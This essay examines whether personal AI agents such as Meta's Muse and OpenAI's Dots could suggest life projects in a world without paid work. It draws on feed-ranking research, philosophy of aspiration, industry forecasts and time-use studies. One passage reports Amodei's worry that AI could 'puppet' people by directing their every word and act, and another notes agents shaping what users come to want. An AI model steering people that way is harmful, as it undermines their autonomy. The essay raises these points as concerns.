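# Personal AI agents as curators of people's projects in a world without paid work

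## Feeds, personal agents and the gap between what people use and what they aspire to

A personal agent is an AI system that keeps a lasting record of one person, makes suggestions unprompted, and acts for that person across many services. Companies already sell early versions. An agent might move a dentist's appointment, or it might suggest that its user learn an instrument, then find her a teacher and book the first lesson. Learning an instrument or running a club is a *project*, a pursuit that organises a person's activity over months or years. A person's *option set* is the set of activities, communities and goals that she knows of and could take up at a given time. It excludes a choir she has never heard of and one that rehearses in a city she cannot reach.

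Suggestions about projects would matter most in a *post-labor world*, a society in which most adults do not need paid work for income and do not organise their lives around it. No such society exists yet. The nearest thing today to a system that fills people's free hours is the *feed*, a ranked stream of items that one platform chooses for a user from its own stock. Feeds have existed long enough for researchers to study how well they serve their users.

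Mara, an invented example, is 45 and her job has ended. In the evenings she watches and enjoys drama serials that an AI system generates to her taste. She also has a vague wish to play the cello, though she has never held one and could not say much about what she would get from it. Her viewing leaves hundreds of hours of records, but the wish leaves almost none, perhaps only that she once listened to a recording of a cello suite to the end. Software that infers what she wants from what she does will detect her taste for serials but not her wish to play the cello.

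### How a feed ranks items

The philosopher Étienne Brown gives a plain account of the machinery. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, follows an earlier description by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray that divides the work into four stages. Moderation removes or flags items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining stock, which may run to millions of items, down to about 500 that might interest this user. A scoring model gives each of the 500 a number, and a final pass adjusts the order so that, for example, one creator does not fill the whole top of the list. A simplified scoring formula looks like this:

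Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr(share) is the predicted chance that this user will share this item, and dwell time is how long she is predicted to spend on it. With these weights, a one-in-ten chance of a share adds as much to the score as a guaranteed like. The predictions are based mainly on how similar users treated similar posts in the past. Real systems have more terms. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten types of engagement, including replying, retweeting and spending at least two minutes on a tweet, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

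*Engagement* is the general word for this kind of measured use, such as clicks, time spent, replies and return visits. The negative terms in the formula show that a feed can score items on other things too, and Brown stresses that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) makes the same point about modern feeds but adds that Twitter's relies predominantly on engagement signals. However, the formula has no term for *endorsement*, a person's considered approval, given later, of how she spent her time. Platforms could ask users for it, but they rarely have such answers, as Milli and colleagues point out, whereas every visit produces clicks.

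### Why use is a poor guide to endorsement

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people want from what they choose. Brown objects to this inference using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires (wanting to keep scrolling) and second-order desires (wanting to be someone who puts the phone down). A person's behaviour shows which desire they acted on, but not whether they wanted to act on it.

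*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) studied social-media sessions in daily life and found that the gap between how long people meant to stay and how long they stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did, with coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36. When the model included the gap, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. So a user may regret one hour-long session but not another, depending on how long they meant to stay, and a platform normally has no record of that intention.

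The best-known field evidence comes from DVD rentals by post. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) uses the records of 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company, who rented 101,545 discs between March and June 2006. Customers paid a flat monthly fee, with no late fees, and could keep up to three discs at a time. They chose films once when adding them to a queue for later, and again when picking a disc at home to watch that night. To separate films that people feel they should watch from films that they simply want to watch, the researchers had 145 American volunteers rate a sample, then used genre, age and other features to extend the scores to the whole catalogue.

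Customers held the "should" films longer. The discs did come back, and a return date cannot show whether anyone watched them, so the data support a milder claim than the paper's title suggests. Holding time was 2% longer for each standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread in scores) towards "should". For films at the two extremes, the model predicts that the same customer will keep a 1942 war documentary 17% longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, or about a day and a half longer. Customers also returned films out of order slightly more often when the more worthy film had come first in the queue, in 13.3% of cases against 11.3%. When Milkman and colleagues analysed customers individually, 55% showed the expected pattern, and the effect shrank as people gained experience with the service. The difference between choosing for later and choosing for now is real but small, and it was measured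 on a technology that has mostly disappeared. A feed has no queue or postal delay, so nearly every choice it records is a choice for now.

An experiment can go further and change what people see. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and how much they would "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles. With the answers they trained one set of models to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. In the main study 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 articles and then received a single recommendation from a pool of ten others. Chance decided whether it matched their predicted actual preference, matched their predicted ideal preference or was random. Both tailored versions beat the random one on every measure. The main comparison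 covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed:

| Outcome | Article matched to actual preference | Article matched to ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (7-point scale) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (7-point scale) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
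| Would use the service again (7-point scale) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

A company that judged the two recommenders by clicks and enjoyment would pick the one that left its readers feeling less well off. However, the experiment covered only one recommended article per reader. Everyone had to read that article, including those who had declined it, although this choice did not alter the significant results. The researchers picked the ten articles partly because they produced large gaps between actual and ideal ratings, so an ordinary day's news would probably produce smaller gaps.

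Milli and colleagues studied Twitter's live feed before the platform became X. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets in each user's algorithmic feed, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that user followed. Participants saw the two sets shuffled together and, for each tweet, said whether they wanted to see more like it.

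Across all tweets, users preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological feed by only 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets the algorithm picked were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm switched on. The algorithm's choices therefore conflicted with users' stated preferences mainly where the content was provocative.

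Ranking feeds by what people say they want can hide opposing political views. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets this way, the feeds showed less anger and partisanship, but largely because tweets from the other political side disappeared. The share of tweets hostile to that side stayed roughly the same. The study had only about twenty tweets per person to rank, so a platform with millions might do better.

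The gap still exists. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Because the researchers chose participants who showed the gap, the interviews can show how people explain it but not how common it is.

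These studies do not all measure the same thing. Strangers scored the DVDs, the readers rated their own ideals, and the Twitter users said what they wanted to see more of. None of the studies asked people weeks later whether the time had been worth it, so they mostly do not measure endorsement in the strict sense.

### Two selves and one session

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that the gap between what people use and what they aspire to would remain even if advertisers did not pay platforms for attention. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host may refill it out of kindness, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would have welcomed the refill.

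Their model splits the user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item in front of it, and if the item appeals, she moves on to the next one without thinking. The thoughtful self looks ahead, and decides whether to open the app at all. Four quantities describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the thoughtful self, for as long as she still wants more.
- W is what the same time would be worth to her elsewhere.
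- q is the chance, after each item, that the thoughtful self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call it "moreishness".

A session then has two phases. In the first, the thoughtful self gains v − W per item for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. In the second she is done, but the impulsive self goes on for an average of p/(1 − p) further items, and each one costs her W. Adding the phases gives:

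Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would fall below zero, she stays away.

Suppose that for Mara's serials v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.9 and p is zero. She watches ten episodes on average, for a net benefit of 10. If the writing improves and q rises to 0.95, she watches 20 episodes and the benefit is 20. If the service instead leaves the writing as it was and adds cliffhangers until p reaches 0.9, she watches 19 episodes and the benefit is 1. A chart of viewing time would barely distinguish the two changes. If the service keeps adding cliffhangers, the benefit turns negative once p passes about 0.91, and Mara cancels. Her viewing drops from about 20 episodes to none, with no earlier decline as a warning.

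The platform in this model wants only to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it can observe how long a session lasts and not how much the user benefits. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a well-meaning third party, such as the maker of a browser plugin that re-ranks a feed, would have the same problem if it too had only behaviour to go on. A personal agent that Mara pays for herself would do no better if it learned only from what she watches. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), a paper on inferring people's motivations from what they do on their devices, describes the gap between revealed behaviour and real benefit as a problem across personal AI applications.

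Engagement can go along with benefit. In another of the model's examples, the more moreish items are also the more valuable ones, and use and benefit rise together for a while before they diverge. Feeds can also serve other aims without losing engagement. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment in which alternative rankings of Facebook, X and Reddit reduced polarization without sacrificing engagement. In that experiment, 9,386 people kept the browser extension for at least a week.

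The model treats the thoughtful self's preferences as the real ones, which is contestable. It also assumes that the thoughtful self can estimate in advance what a session is worth to her, which is plausible for serials but much less so for the cello.

### Aspiration

The philosopher Agnes Callard uses *aspiration* for the effort to come to care about something whose value one only partly grasps so far. Her example in *Proleptic Reasons* is a person who sets out to appreciate classical music. She knows she cannot yet hear what there is to appreciate, and she wants to improve. The student in Callard's book, according to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, has to work to keep herself awake. Callard calls the student's reason for going on "proleptic", roughly "anticipatory", and argues that it cannot be derived from the desires she already has, because learning to value something new differs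 from satisfying the values she started with. Another review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that Callard's aspirants seem to have no actual desire for their pursuits, only intellectual respect for them. On either view, aspirants need help. Callard says they need parents, teachers and coaches because they can see that their own idea of the value is insufficient, in a passage from the book quoted in DemystifySci's *become your future self*.

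An aspiration like Mara's is harder for a recommender to handle than the ideal preferences that Khambatta and colleagues measured. Their participants could look at a headline and say how much they would ideally like to read the article. Mara can say that she would like to play the cello, but she doesn't yet know what playing is like, and three years of practice would change the person answering. Her low use of cello music isn't evidence against the wish, because one would expect low use at the start of an aspiration as well as with a passing fancy. A good teacher tells the two apart by trying things and watching what happens. Brown thinks that automated recommendations can help people in a similar way, by prompting them to question who they are, if they can see why the system made those recommendations.

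### What changes when an agent replaces a feed

A feed can show Mara a video of a cellist but cannot suggest that she close the app and go to a lesson, because it chooses only among its own items and its ranking does not score an evening spent elsewhere. An agent can make suggestions about any part of her life, so it can compare watching a serial with going to a lesson, seeing a friend or going to bed early. *Design Sketches* (2026), labelled a rough research note by the research group Forethought, includes a recommender that would keep track of when users endorsed doing something else, such as taking a nap or going for a walk, and a tutor that would propose a course after noticing that someone kept looking up a topic.

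Platforms already store long behavioural histories, but each covers only what happened on that platform. A personal agent could connect a remark about the cello in October with a free afternoon in March and with how Mara felt after the last class she tried. Relying on that record, the agent might also keep steering her towards what she wanted years earlier. Her wants may also change over time partly because of the agent.

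An agent can also act. It can hire the instrument, write to the teacher and clear Tuesday afternoons, which may be all the help Mara needed to start lessons. But a wrong guess can then do more harm. A bad item in a feed wastes a few minutes, whereas a bad project can take a season and a good deal of money, and involve other people who were counting on her. All the studies above concern films, articles and posts. They give good reason to expect that an agent trained on what people use would misread Mara, but they don't show how large the error would be when the choice is about a project.

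Finally, the agent may be the only way a person hears about things to do. Someone who dislikes a feed today still hears about things from colleagues, other apps and posters in shop windows. If Mara comes to ask one agent about everything, she won't consider options it never mentions, and she will have little means of noticing what is missing. Outsiders would struggle to notice too. Milli and colleagues could audit Twitter's algorithm because the platform also offered a chronological timeline for comparison, and they warn that the algorithm affects even that timeline by gradually shaping whom people follow. There is no similar baseline for what Mara would have done without her agent's suggestions.

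## Forecasts that agents will suggest what people do with their time

People often conflate two forecasts. One is that paid work will stop organising most adults' lives. The other is that personal agents will suggest what people do, whom they meet and what goals they pursue.

The end of paid work and the use of agents to suggest activities could each happen without the other. People without jobs could still hear about a choir from a neighbour or a noticeboard, and an agent could plan the evenings and weekends of people who still work. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, is the best-known backer of the forecast about agents, and he expects employment to rise. The philosophers John Danaher and Nick Bostrom, who each wrote a book about life after work, mainly asked what people would still find worth doing.

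### Zuckerberg's case for personal agents

In Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that everyone should have a personal superintelligence, an AI that exceeds human ability, to help them reach their goals, be a better friend and "grow to become the person you aspire to be". He wrote that others in the industry instead want to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a "dole". He argued that 90% of people farmed to survive two hundred years ago, and that technology has since freed much of humanity to choose its own pursuits. If that trend continues, he argued, people will spend less time in productivity software and more time creating things and connecting with each other. He called the rest of the decade decisive but gave no date for the arrival of personal superintelligence.

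His 10 August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, is more concrete. He writes that everyone will have an agent working around the clock on their "relationships, health, career, finances, home management, hobbies, and more". He says his own agent monitors his sleep and gives him feedback as he trains. Because his daughter loves to bake, the agent also plans recipes for the two of them each weekend and orders the ingredients. He predicts that people will also have a tutor and coach with unlimited patience that can teach adults new languages, job skills and hobbies. He expects people to have superintelligence at their disposal "in the next few years".

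Zuckerberg says people should decide what matters in their own lives because there is no single objective account of the best life. He thinks an agent should share its user's goals, not the company's. This is easiest to apply when the user already has goals, as in the baking example, where the girl liked baking before the agent planned any recipes. But Mara has only a vague wish to play the cello, and an agent that encouraged it, or suggested pottery instead, would help shape what she comes to want.

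Zuckerberg also argues that wide adoption would show that agents serve people well. He reasons that people won't trust an agent with sensitive details if it acts against their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinise agents, developers must have solved the problem of aligning them with individuals. Research on feeds counts against this inference. In Khambatta and colleagues' study, readers more often chose the articles that left them feeling worse off, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people keep using a service until its net benefit to them falls to zero. Billions of users would be good evidence that agents are useful for something, perhaps dealing with the electricity company, but much weaker evidence that they make good suggestions about how to live.

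The psychologist Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, objects to the domestic scenes. In *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, Osmonbekov (2026) quotes her asking what the AI does in that kitchen that a loving father couldn't or wouldn't want to do. She says Zuckerberg's plan would "delegate things that other people savor". Her objection seems right about choosing the recipe with a child, but less so about ordering the flour. It also applies mainly to people who already have something to savour, and an agent could help others find it.

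Other advocates want open-source personal agents that no large company controls. These agents would hold the record of a person's life and act as fiduciaries, bound to put that person's interests first. The plans cover much the same areas as Zuckerberg's, including education, hobbies, friendship and romance, and add politics. These advocates expect commercial agents to stick mostly to errands such as booking holidays, because introducing people to each other or representing them in politics is riskier for a company and earns it little. They mainly argue for what should be built and make few predictions about what most people will use.

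### Whether paid work will end

The forecast that people will do less paid work is much older than the one about agents. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, that within a hundred years people would work about 15 hours a week. Countries like Britain have grown richer by roughly as much as he predicted, but with four years left, full-time work is still the norm there.

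Keynes expected people to work less because they would have enough, while recent versions of the forecast rely on machines being able to do the work. Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, defines work as activity that people perform for an economic reward. He argues that machines can take over much of it and that people should welcome this, because most jobs are bad for those who do them and are hard to fix. He is more worried about automation in the rest of life, because if machines also make the discoveries and solve the social problems, people's efforts will no longer make much difference to what happens. His preferred remedy is a "virtual utopia", in which people devote themselves to games and similar pursuits whose stakes are partly invented. He is arguing about what is possible and desirable more than predicting when it will happen.

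In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) offers a thought experiment, not a forecast. He supposes that the development of AI goes well and asks what would be left for people to do. He calls the loss of jobs shallow redundancy. Deep redundancy goes further, because nobody has a practical need to make an effort at anything, even in their free time. Shopping is one of his examples. Someone may love hunting for the right lamp, but if a system knew her taste well enough to choose a better one than she would, her search would have no purpose except her enjoyment of it. The same reasoning applies to the forecast agents, since an agent good enough to find someone the ideal pastime would also remove the practical reason for looking. Bostrom thinks that plenty could still remain, such as pleasure, rich experience, activities that people value for their own sake, and purposes that they set themselves or take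 on for one another.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "powerful AI" might arrive as early as 2026. He expected people to keep working for a while after that by specialising in whatever machines do least well. In the long run, he thought AI would become so capable and cheap that the present economic system would no longer make sense. He thought meaning comes mostly from relationships, not economic labour, and that people could still spend years on a very difficult project even if a machine could do it better. He also liked the idea of an AI coach that studies how a person deals with others and helps them improve.

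Amodei's tone had changed by *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He repeated a warning that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also worried that AI systems could in effect "puppet" people by watching them and telling them what to do and say at every moment, so that their lives go well but lack freedom and any pride of accomplishment. He therefore takes seriously both the forecast of job losses and the forecast that agents will suggest what people do with their time, and he fears that the second could lead to this kind of control.

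His warning about jobs describes unemployment, in which people lose their jobs but still need wages, rather than a post-labor world. Most adults could live without paid work only if machines could do the work, employers chose to use them, and people received income from something other than wages. Engineers can bring about only the first of these conditions. The third depends on taxes, politics and who owns the machines.

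Experts disagree even about when machines will be able to do the work, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 10% by 2037 but 50% only by 2116. The two 50% dates should be close together, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, so even 2047 isn't a forecast of when work will end. The survey also predates all the agents now on sale.

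Economists who expect work to last give several reasons. David Autor, in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), argued that when machines take over some of a job's tasks, they usually make the remaining tasks more valuable. A builder with a digger still needs judgement, and that judgement is worth more because he can move more earth. This argument weakens as fewer tasks remain. Daron Acemoglu doubted that this would happen quickly, and in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) he estimated that AI would profitably take over or assist with just under 5% of tasks within ten years. He too was writing before companies sold agents that act for days without supervision, and his estimate assumed that AI in the following decade would be good mainly at the kinds of task it could already do.

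Zuckerberg argues that work will last because compute (the processing power that AI runs on) will be finite, however clever AI becomes. Using it for one thing means not using it for another, so if people can use it to invent very valuable things, he thinks it would be wasteful to automate existing jobs with it instead. He predicts "more employment over time rather than less" and imagines one-person studios that design toys or furniture, designers of games and adventures, and "personal biologists" who formulate treatments. But he expects a much harder transition if the companies that concentrate on automating office work take the lead.

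Pascual Restrepo worked out what this kind of scarcity would do to pay in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that compute can do every economically valuable task and that the supply of it keeps growing. People may still have work in his model, but their wages settle at the cost of the compute that would replace them:

Hourly wage = (price of one unit of compute) × (units needed to do an hour of the person's work)

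Suppose a machine needs two units of compute to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, and each unit rents for $15. Nobody will pay her more than $30 for that hour. If engineers make the software ten times more efficient, the limit drops to $3, unless the price of compute has also risen tenfold because people have found better uses for it. Zuckerberg's scarcity argument is about the price going up, but he also told investors in October 2026 that Meta aims to make its agent more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta's Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. Gains like that reduce the number of units needed. His argument gives a reason to think that people will have something to do, but whether it would pay enough to live on depends on whether the price of compute rises faster than the number of units falls. Restrepo also finds that wages shrink towards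 zero as a share of all income, so in his model people could still work while most income came from other sources.

The limit doesn't apply where customers want a person, as they may with a nurse or a live cellist. So many jobs might remain even when machines can do everything, or many people might lose theirs well before then. Nobody has a method for settling which will happen. The forecast about agents no longer depends on the answer, because companies have started selling the agents.

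### What Meta, OpenAI and their rivals sell

Meta launched an agent called Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Users message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. It runs on a separate computer in Meta's data centres and has its own browser, so it can fill in forms and keep working after the user closes the app. Meta claims in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that once someone shares a long-term goal, Muse helps them develop a plan, coordinates their time and money, and then "advances the work on its own". Meta also says that Muse remembers details mentioned only once and makes suggestions unprompted. Marketing material quoted by The National (2026) describes Muse as "always working with your goals and suggesting ideas".

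Meta's examples are more modest. Muse can sell a car for a better price, lower a bill or adjust a training plan when the user's schedule changes. It can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list, then suggest a dinner party menu that suits the guests' diets. The most ambitious cases in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) are a yearlong exercise plan and a new business. Both are projects, but the user supplies the goal. Meta says that Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or buys anything.

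OpenAI announced its Dots agents three weeks later at its developers' conference. The launch post, *dots のご紹介* (2026) in its Japanese version, promises an agent that learns what matters to its owner and can work towards her goals 24 hours a day. It also suggests that bold ideas and projects she had shelved for lack of time or help will begin to look achievable. When a dot has no task, it does what OpenAI calls proactive research, looking through the apps its owner has connected. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports that in this mode it can read but cannot send messages or change anything.

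At first Dots was geared more towards office work. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide, and its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, focuses more on life at home. A dot might catch an unexpected rise in an internet bill, claim a refund because a television has dropped $300 in price, or watch for flats within a budget. Two of the examples are closer to projects. In one, a woman is organising a volunteer event, and her dot spots a clash and helps rearrange the shifts. In the other, a dot helps someone build a website for a sideline business and then keeps looking for customers. Again, both people had decided what to do before the dot got involved.

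The Indian Express names Instinct, Grok Bot and Microsoft's Autopilot as competitors to Meta's Muse, and Siegler's *Profoundly Proactive* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing another, called Duet. Apple and Google already hold people's email and calendars, which gives them an advantage. But at the end of October, The Daily Upside's *Meta's Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result* judged that Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini Spark still lacked many of Muse's abilities.

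### How many people use them, and for what

Muse spread quickly. Infobae's *Muse, app de IA de Meta, superó los 10 millones de descargas* (2026) reports estimates by Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. Americans downloaded Muse more than 10 million times in its first 40 days, compared with 3.7 million for the ChatGPT app in its first 40 days. By 16 October, about 2.5 million people were using Muse each day. Of its new users, 30% were still using it after one week and 23% after two, compared with 19% and 16% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok taken together.

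Meta paid for some of that growth. Sensor Tower estimated that Meta spent 39% of its October advertising budget on promoting Muse, and the company could also promote it to the 3.6 billion people who use its other services daily. Zuckerberg's figures broadly agree with the outside estimates. He told investors that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Global News, *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*) and that about a quarter of users were active on a given day.

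Zuckerberg said on the same call that shopping was the most common use, and that people also tended to use it for personal productivity and for connecting to services such as email and calendars.

 

Outlets disagree about how much users spend. Asianet Newsable reports that more than a quarter of users average over $200 in purchases, while Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* puts the average purchase at $200.

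Much less is known about Dots. In December OpenAI said ChatGPT as a whole had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). Those totals don't show how many people have set up a dot or kept giving it work.

All these numbers measure engagement over a few weeks with a heavily promoted product in two countries. A user who returns on day 14 to reorder coffee counts the same as one who returns to learn Portuguese.

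### From errands to projects

Agents will plausibly move from errands to projects. An agent that handles Mara's email and calendar already has much of the information it would need to suggest a cello class, and it can book one. If it handles her bills well, she may trust it with larger matters. The companies that make agents also have a reason to build in suggestions. Siegler, an investor who likes these products, observes that most people have no idea what to do with them. A tool that can do anything gives its user no obvious place to start, and he thinks unprompted suggestions will get people started and keep them going. The same feature could suggest how someone without a job might spend a free Tuesday.

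However, the suggestions that impress Siegler are small. One agent reminded him to answer a message before a deadline, and another found old emails relevant to a question in a thread. He values them because they save him tedious work, perhaps five minutes at a time. In each case, the agent could tell what would help from a deadline or an unanswered question already in his inbox, whereas Mara's inbox contains nothing about the cello.

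Errands are also easier to get right. When a dot claims a refund, the result is clear within days, and nearly everyone would want the money. If an agent suggests the cello, Mara may need a year to know whether the suggestion was good, and by then her tastes will have changed, partly because of the lessons. A long record of successful refunds is weak evidence that the suggestion is good. She also can't hand over the main part of the project, because the lessons would be pointless if the agent did the practising.

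Products already on sale support part of the agent forecast. Millions of people are willing to let an agent into their accounts, and companies have built agents that remember, act and make suggestions unprompted. Meta and OpenAI also claim that their agents can work toward a long-term goal, though neither launch post gives figures on how many users finished a plan or were glad they had started. It is still extrapolation to say that agents will propose the goals too, or that people will take up such proposals for years and later endorse the result. Early use, led by shopping, is closer to what the open-source advocates predicted of large companies than to Zuckerberg's coach. But six weeks is too short for a yearlong exercise plan to have succeeded or failed, and most of Muse's first users presumably still had jobs.

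## What a job decides for people, and what they do without one

A full-time job settles much of a person's week before any agent makes a suggestion. Suppose Mara used to run the payroll at a hospital. She worked 40 hours a week and travelled for another five. She had to pay 3,000 people by the 28th of each month, so she rarely wondered what to aim for in the week before. The hospital chose her colleagues, and one of them talked her into joining a quiz team. If she got a payslip wrong, somebody rang to complain. The job also gave her an answer when strangers asked what she did.

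Employers start some of people's projects and rule out others. When the hospital where Mara worked changed its software, she spent a year learning the new system and teaching it to the other staff. The hospital picked that goal for its own purposes and paid her to accept it. She would never have chosen it as a pastime, but she came to enjoy it. Her working hours also ruled out a beginners' string class on Wednesday mornings.

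### Jahoda and the village of Marienthal

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda developed the best-known account of what people get from a job besides money. It grew out of research in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large employer, a textile factory, closed during the Great Depression. Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published the results in 1933 as *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* ("The Unemployed of Marienthal"). The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Loans from the village library fell by about half in two years, even though the library had stopped charging for them. The researchers called the free time a "tragic gift", a phrase that *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) repeats in its account of Jahoda's theory.

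Jahoda called income the manifest function of a job, because it is the reason people give for having one. She also named five latent functions, which are side effects that nobody intended but that she thought people need for their mental health:

- Time structure is a fixed rhythm to the day, week and year. People live by such rhythms from nursery school onwards, and Jahoda thought they struggle to create their own when a job ends.
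- Social contact means regularly meeting people outside the family.
- Collective purpose is the sense of being useful to others and part of something larger.
- Status is the respect that a person gets from those around her and from society.
- Activity means being busy. Jahoda thought that people tend towards idleness unless someone else sets them goals.

Feedback on how well a person is doing isn't a separate item, though the complaints about Mara's payslips gave her plenty of it.

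Jahoda accepted that hobbies and volunteering provide some of the same things, but she thought they could rarely replace a job completely. Paul and colleagues tested this by combining earlier studies. Employed people scored higher than unemployed people on all five latent functions, and higher than people outside the labour force, such as students and the retired. Together with income, the five functions accounted for 19% of the variation in mental health. Some of this link may exist because poor mental health can lead people to lose their jobs.

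### Where the hours go after a job ends

Time diaries show more directly what people do. In the American Time Use Survey, each person records how she spent a single day. *Time Use during the Great Recession* (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2013) used the diaries from 2003 to 2010 to estimate where lost working hours went. About half went to leisure, mostly sleep and television, and about 30% to work around the home. Job search took between 2% and 6%.

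Retirement can be studied more closely, because researchers know when it is coming and can interview the same people before and after. Olds, Burton and colleagues (2018), in *One day you'll wake up and won't have to go to work*, followed 105 Australians from six months before they retired to a year afterwards. At each point, participants recalled four days in intervals as short as five minutes. Their work fell by 122 minutes a day, or about 14 hours a week, and their travel by 25 minutes a day. The drop in work looks small because it is averaged over all seven days and because some people worked part-time before or after retiring.

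The table compares these retirees with the Americans in the recession. The American figures come from a 2011 draft of the recession study, as listed by Blackman (2011) in *The bulk of foregone market work time during the recent recession*. They differ slightly from the published figures.

| Use of the freed time | Americans in the recession (share of lost working hours) | Australian retirees (share of time freed from work and travel) |
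|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 20% | 21% |
| Television (Americans) or all screens (Australians) | 12% | 22% |
| Housework and other chores | 28% | 37% |
| Care of children and other adults | 10% | No separate figure |
| Own health care, education and civic activities | 12% | No separate figure |
| Other leisure, such as music and exercise | 15% | 16% |

Sleep, screens and chores took 60% of the Americans' lost hours and 80% of the time the Australians gained. The American figure for screens is too low, because recreational computer use is counted under other leisure. Neither study reports time spent in clubs separately. Education, health care and civic life took about an eighth of the Americans' lost hours, while the Australians' time for socialising and culture hardly changed. However, Olds and colleagues counted study and unpaid work as work, so the table would not show the change if a retiree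 swapped her job for a course or volunteering in a charity shop.

The Americans in the recession differ from people in a post-labor world in ways that probably affected how they used their time. Many had lost income and needed another job, and unemployment carries a stigma. *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment* quotes Jahoda's remark that unemployed people "do not enjoy their 'leisure'". The diaries don't show how many of the extra hours in bed were restful.

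The Australian retirees had fewer such troubles. Most said they left partly because they wanted a different life, and only 12 mentioned redundancy. Their household income fell by about a third but remained comfortable, at about 60,000 Australian dollars a year. On average, they were less depressed and stressed a year after retiring than before. That is encouraging for a world without paid work, but they were 63 on average, more than half had degrees, and they had spent decades developing tastes and making friends.

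Retirees often do more of what they already did. *Changes in leisure-time physical activity and sedentary behaviour at retirement* reports that French people who retired between 1998 and 2001 gained about two hours a week of active leisure. The ranking of their activities stayed the same, with walking first and gardening second, followed for men by cycling, swimming and running. Some may have taken up new activities, but as a group they spent more time on familiar ones. Retirees also sit more. *Changes in Sedentary Behaviours and Associations with Physical Activity through Retirement* reports that over six years, new retirees' sitting time rose by 8.4 hours a week, while their active leisure rose by only 2.5. Their computer use grew more than their reading or television viewing.

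### Young men and video games

Retirees may have formed their habits long before they stopped work, so young people are a better guide to those who would never have a job. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2020) compared American time-use diaries from 2004–7 with those from 2014–17, leaving out full-time students under 25. Among men aged 21 to 30, paid work fell by 1.8 hours a week and leisure rose by 2.3. Recreational computing rose by 2.7 hours, more than the whole gain in leisure, and games accounted for 1.8 of those hours. Among young men without jobs, it rose from 5.4 hours a week to 12, nearly twice as long as they spent socialising. Recreational computing did not increase among men aged 31 to 55.

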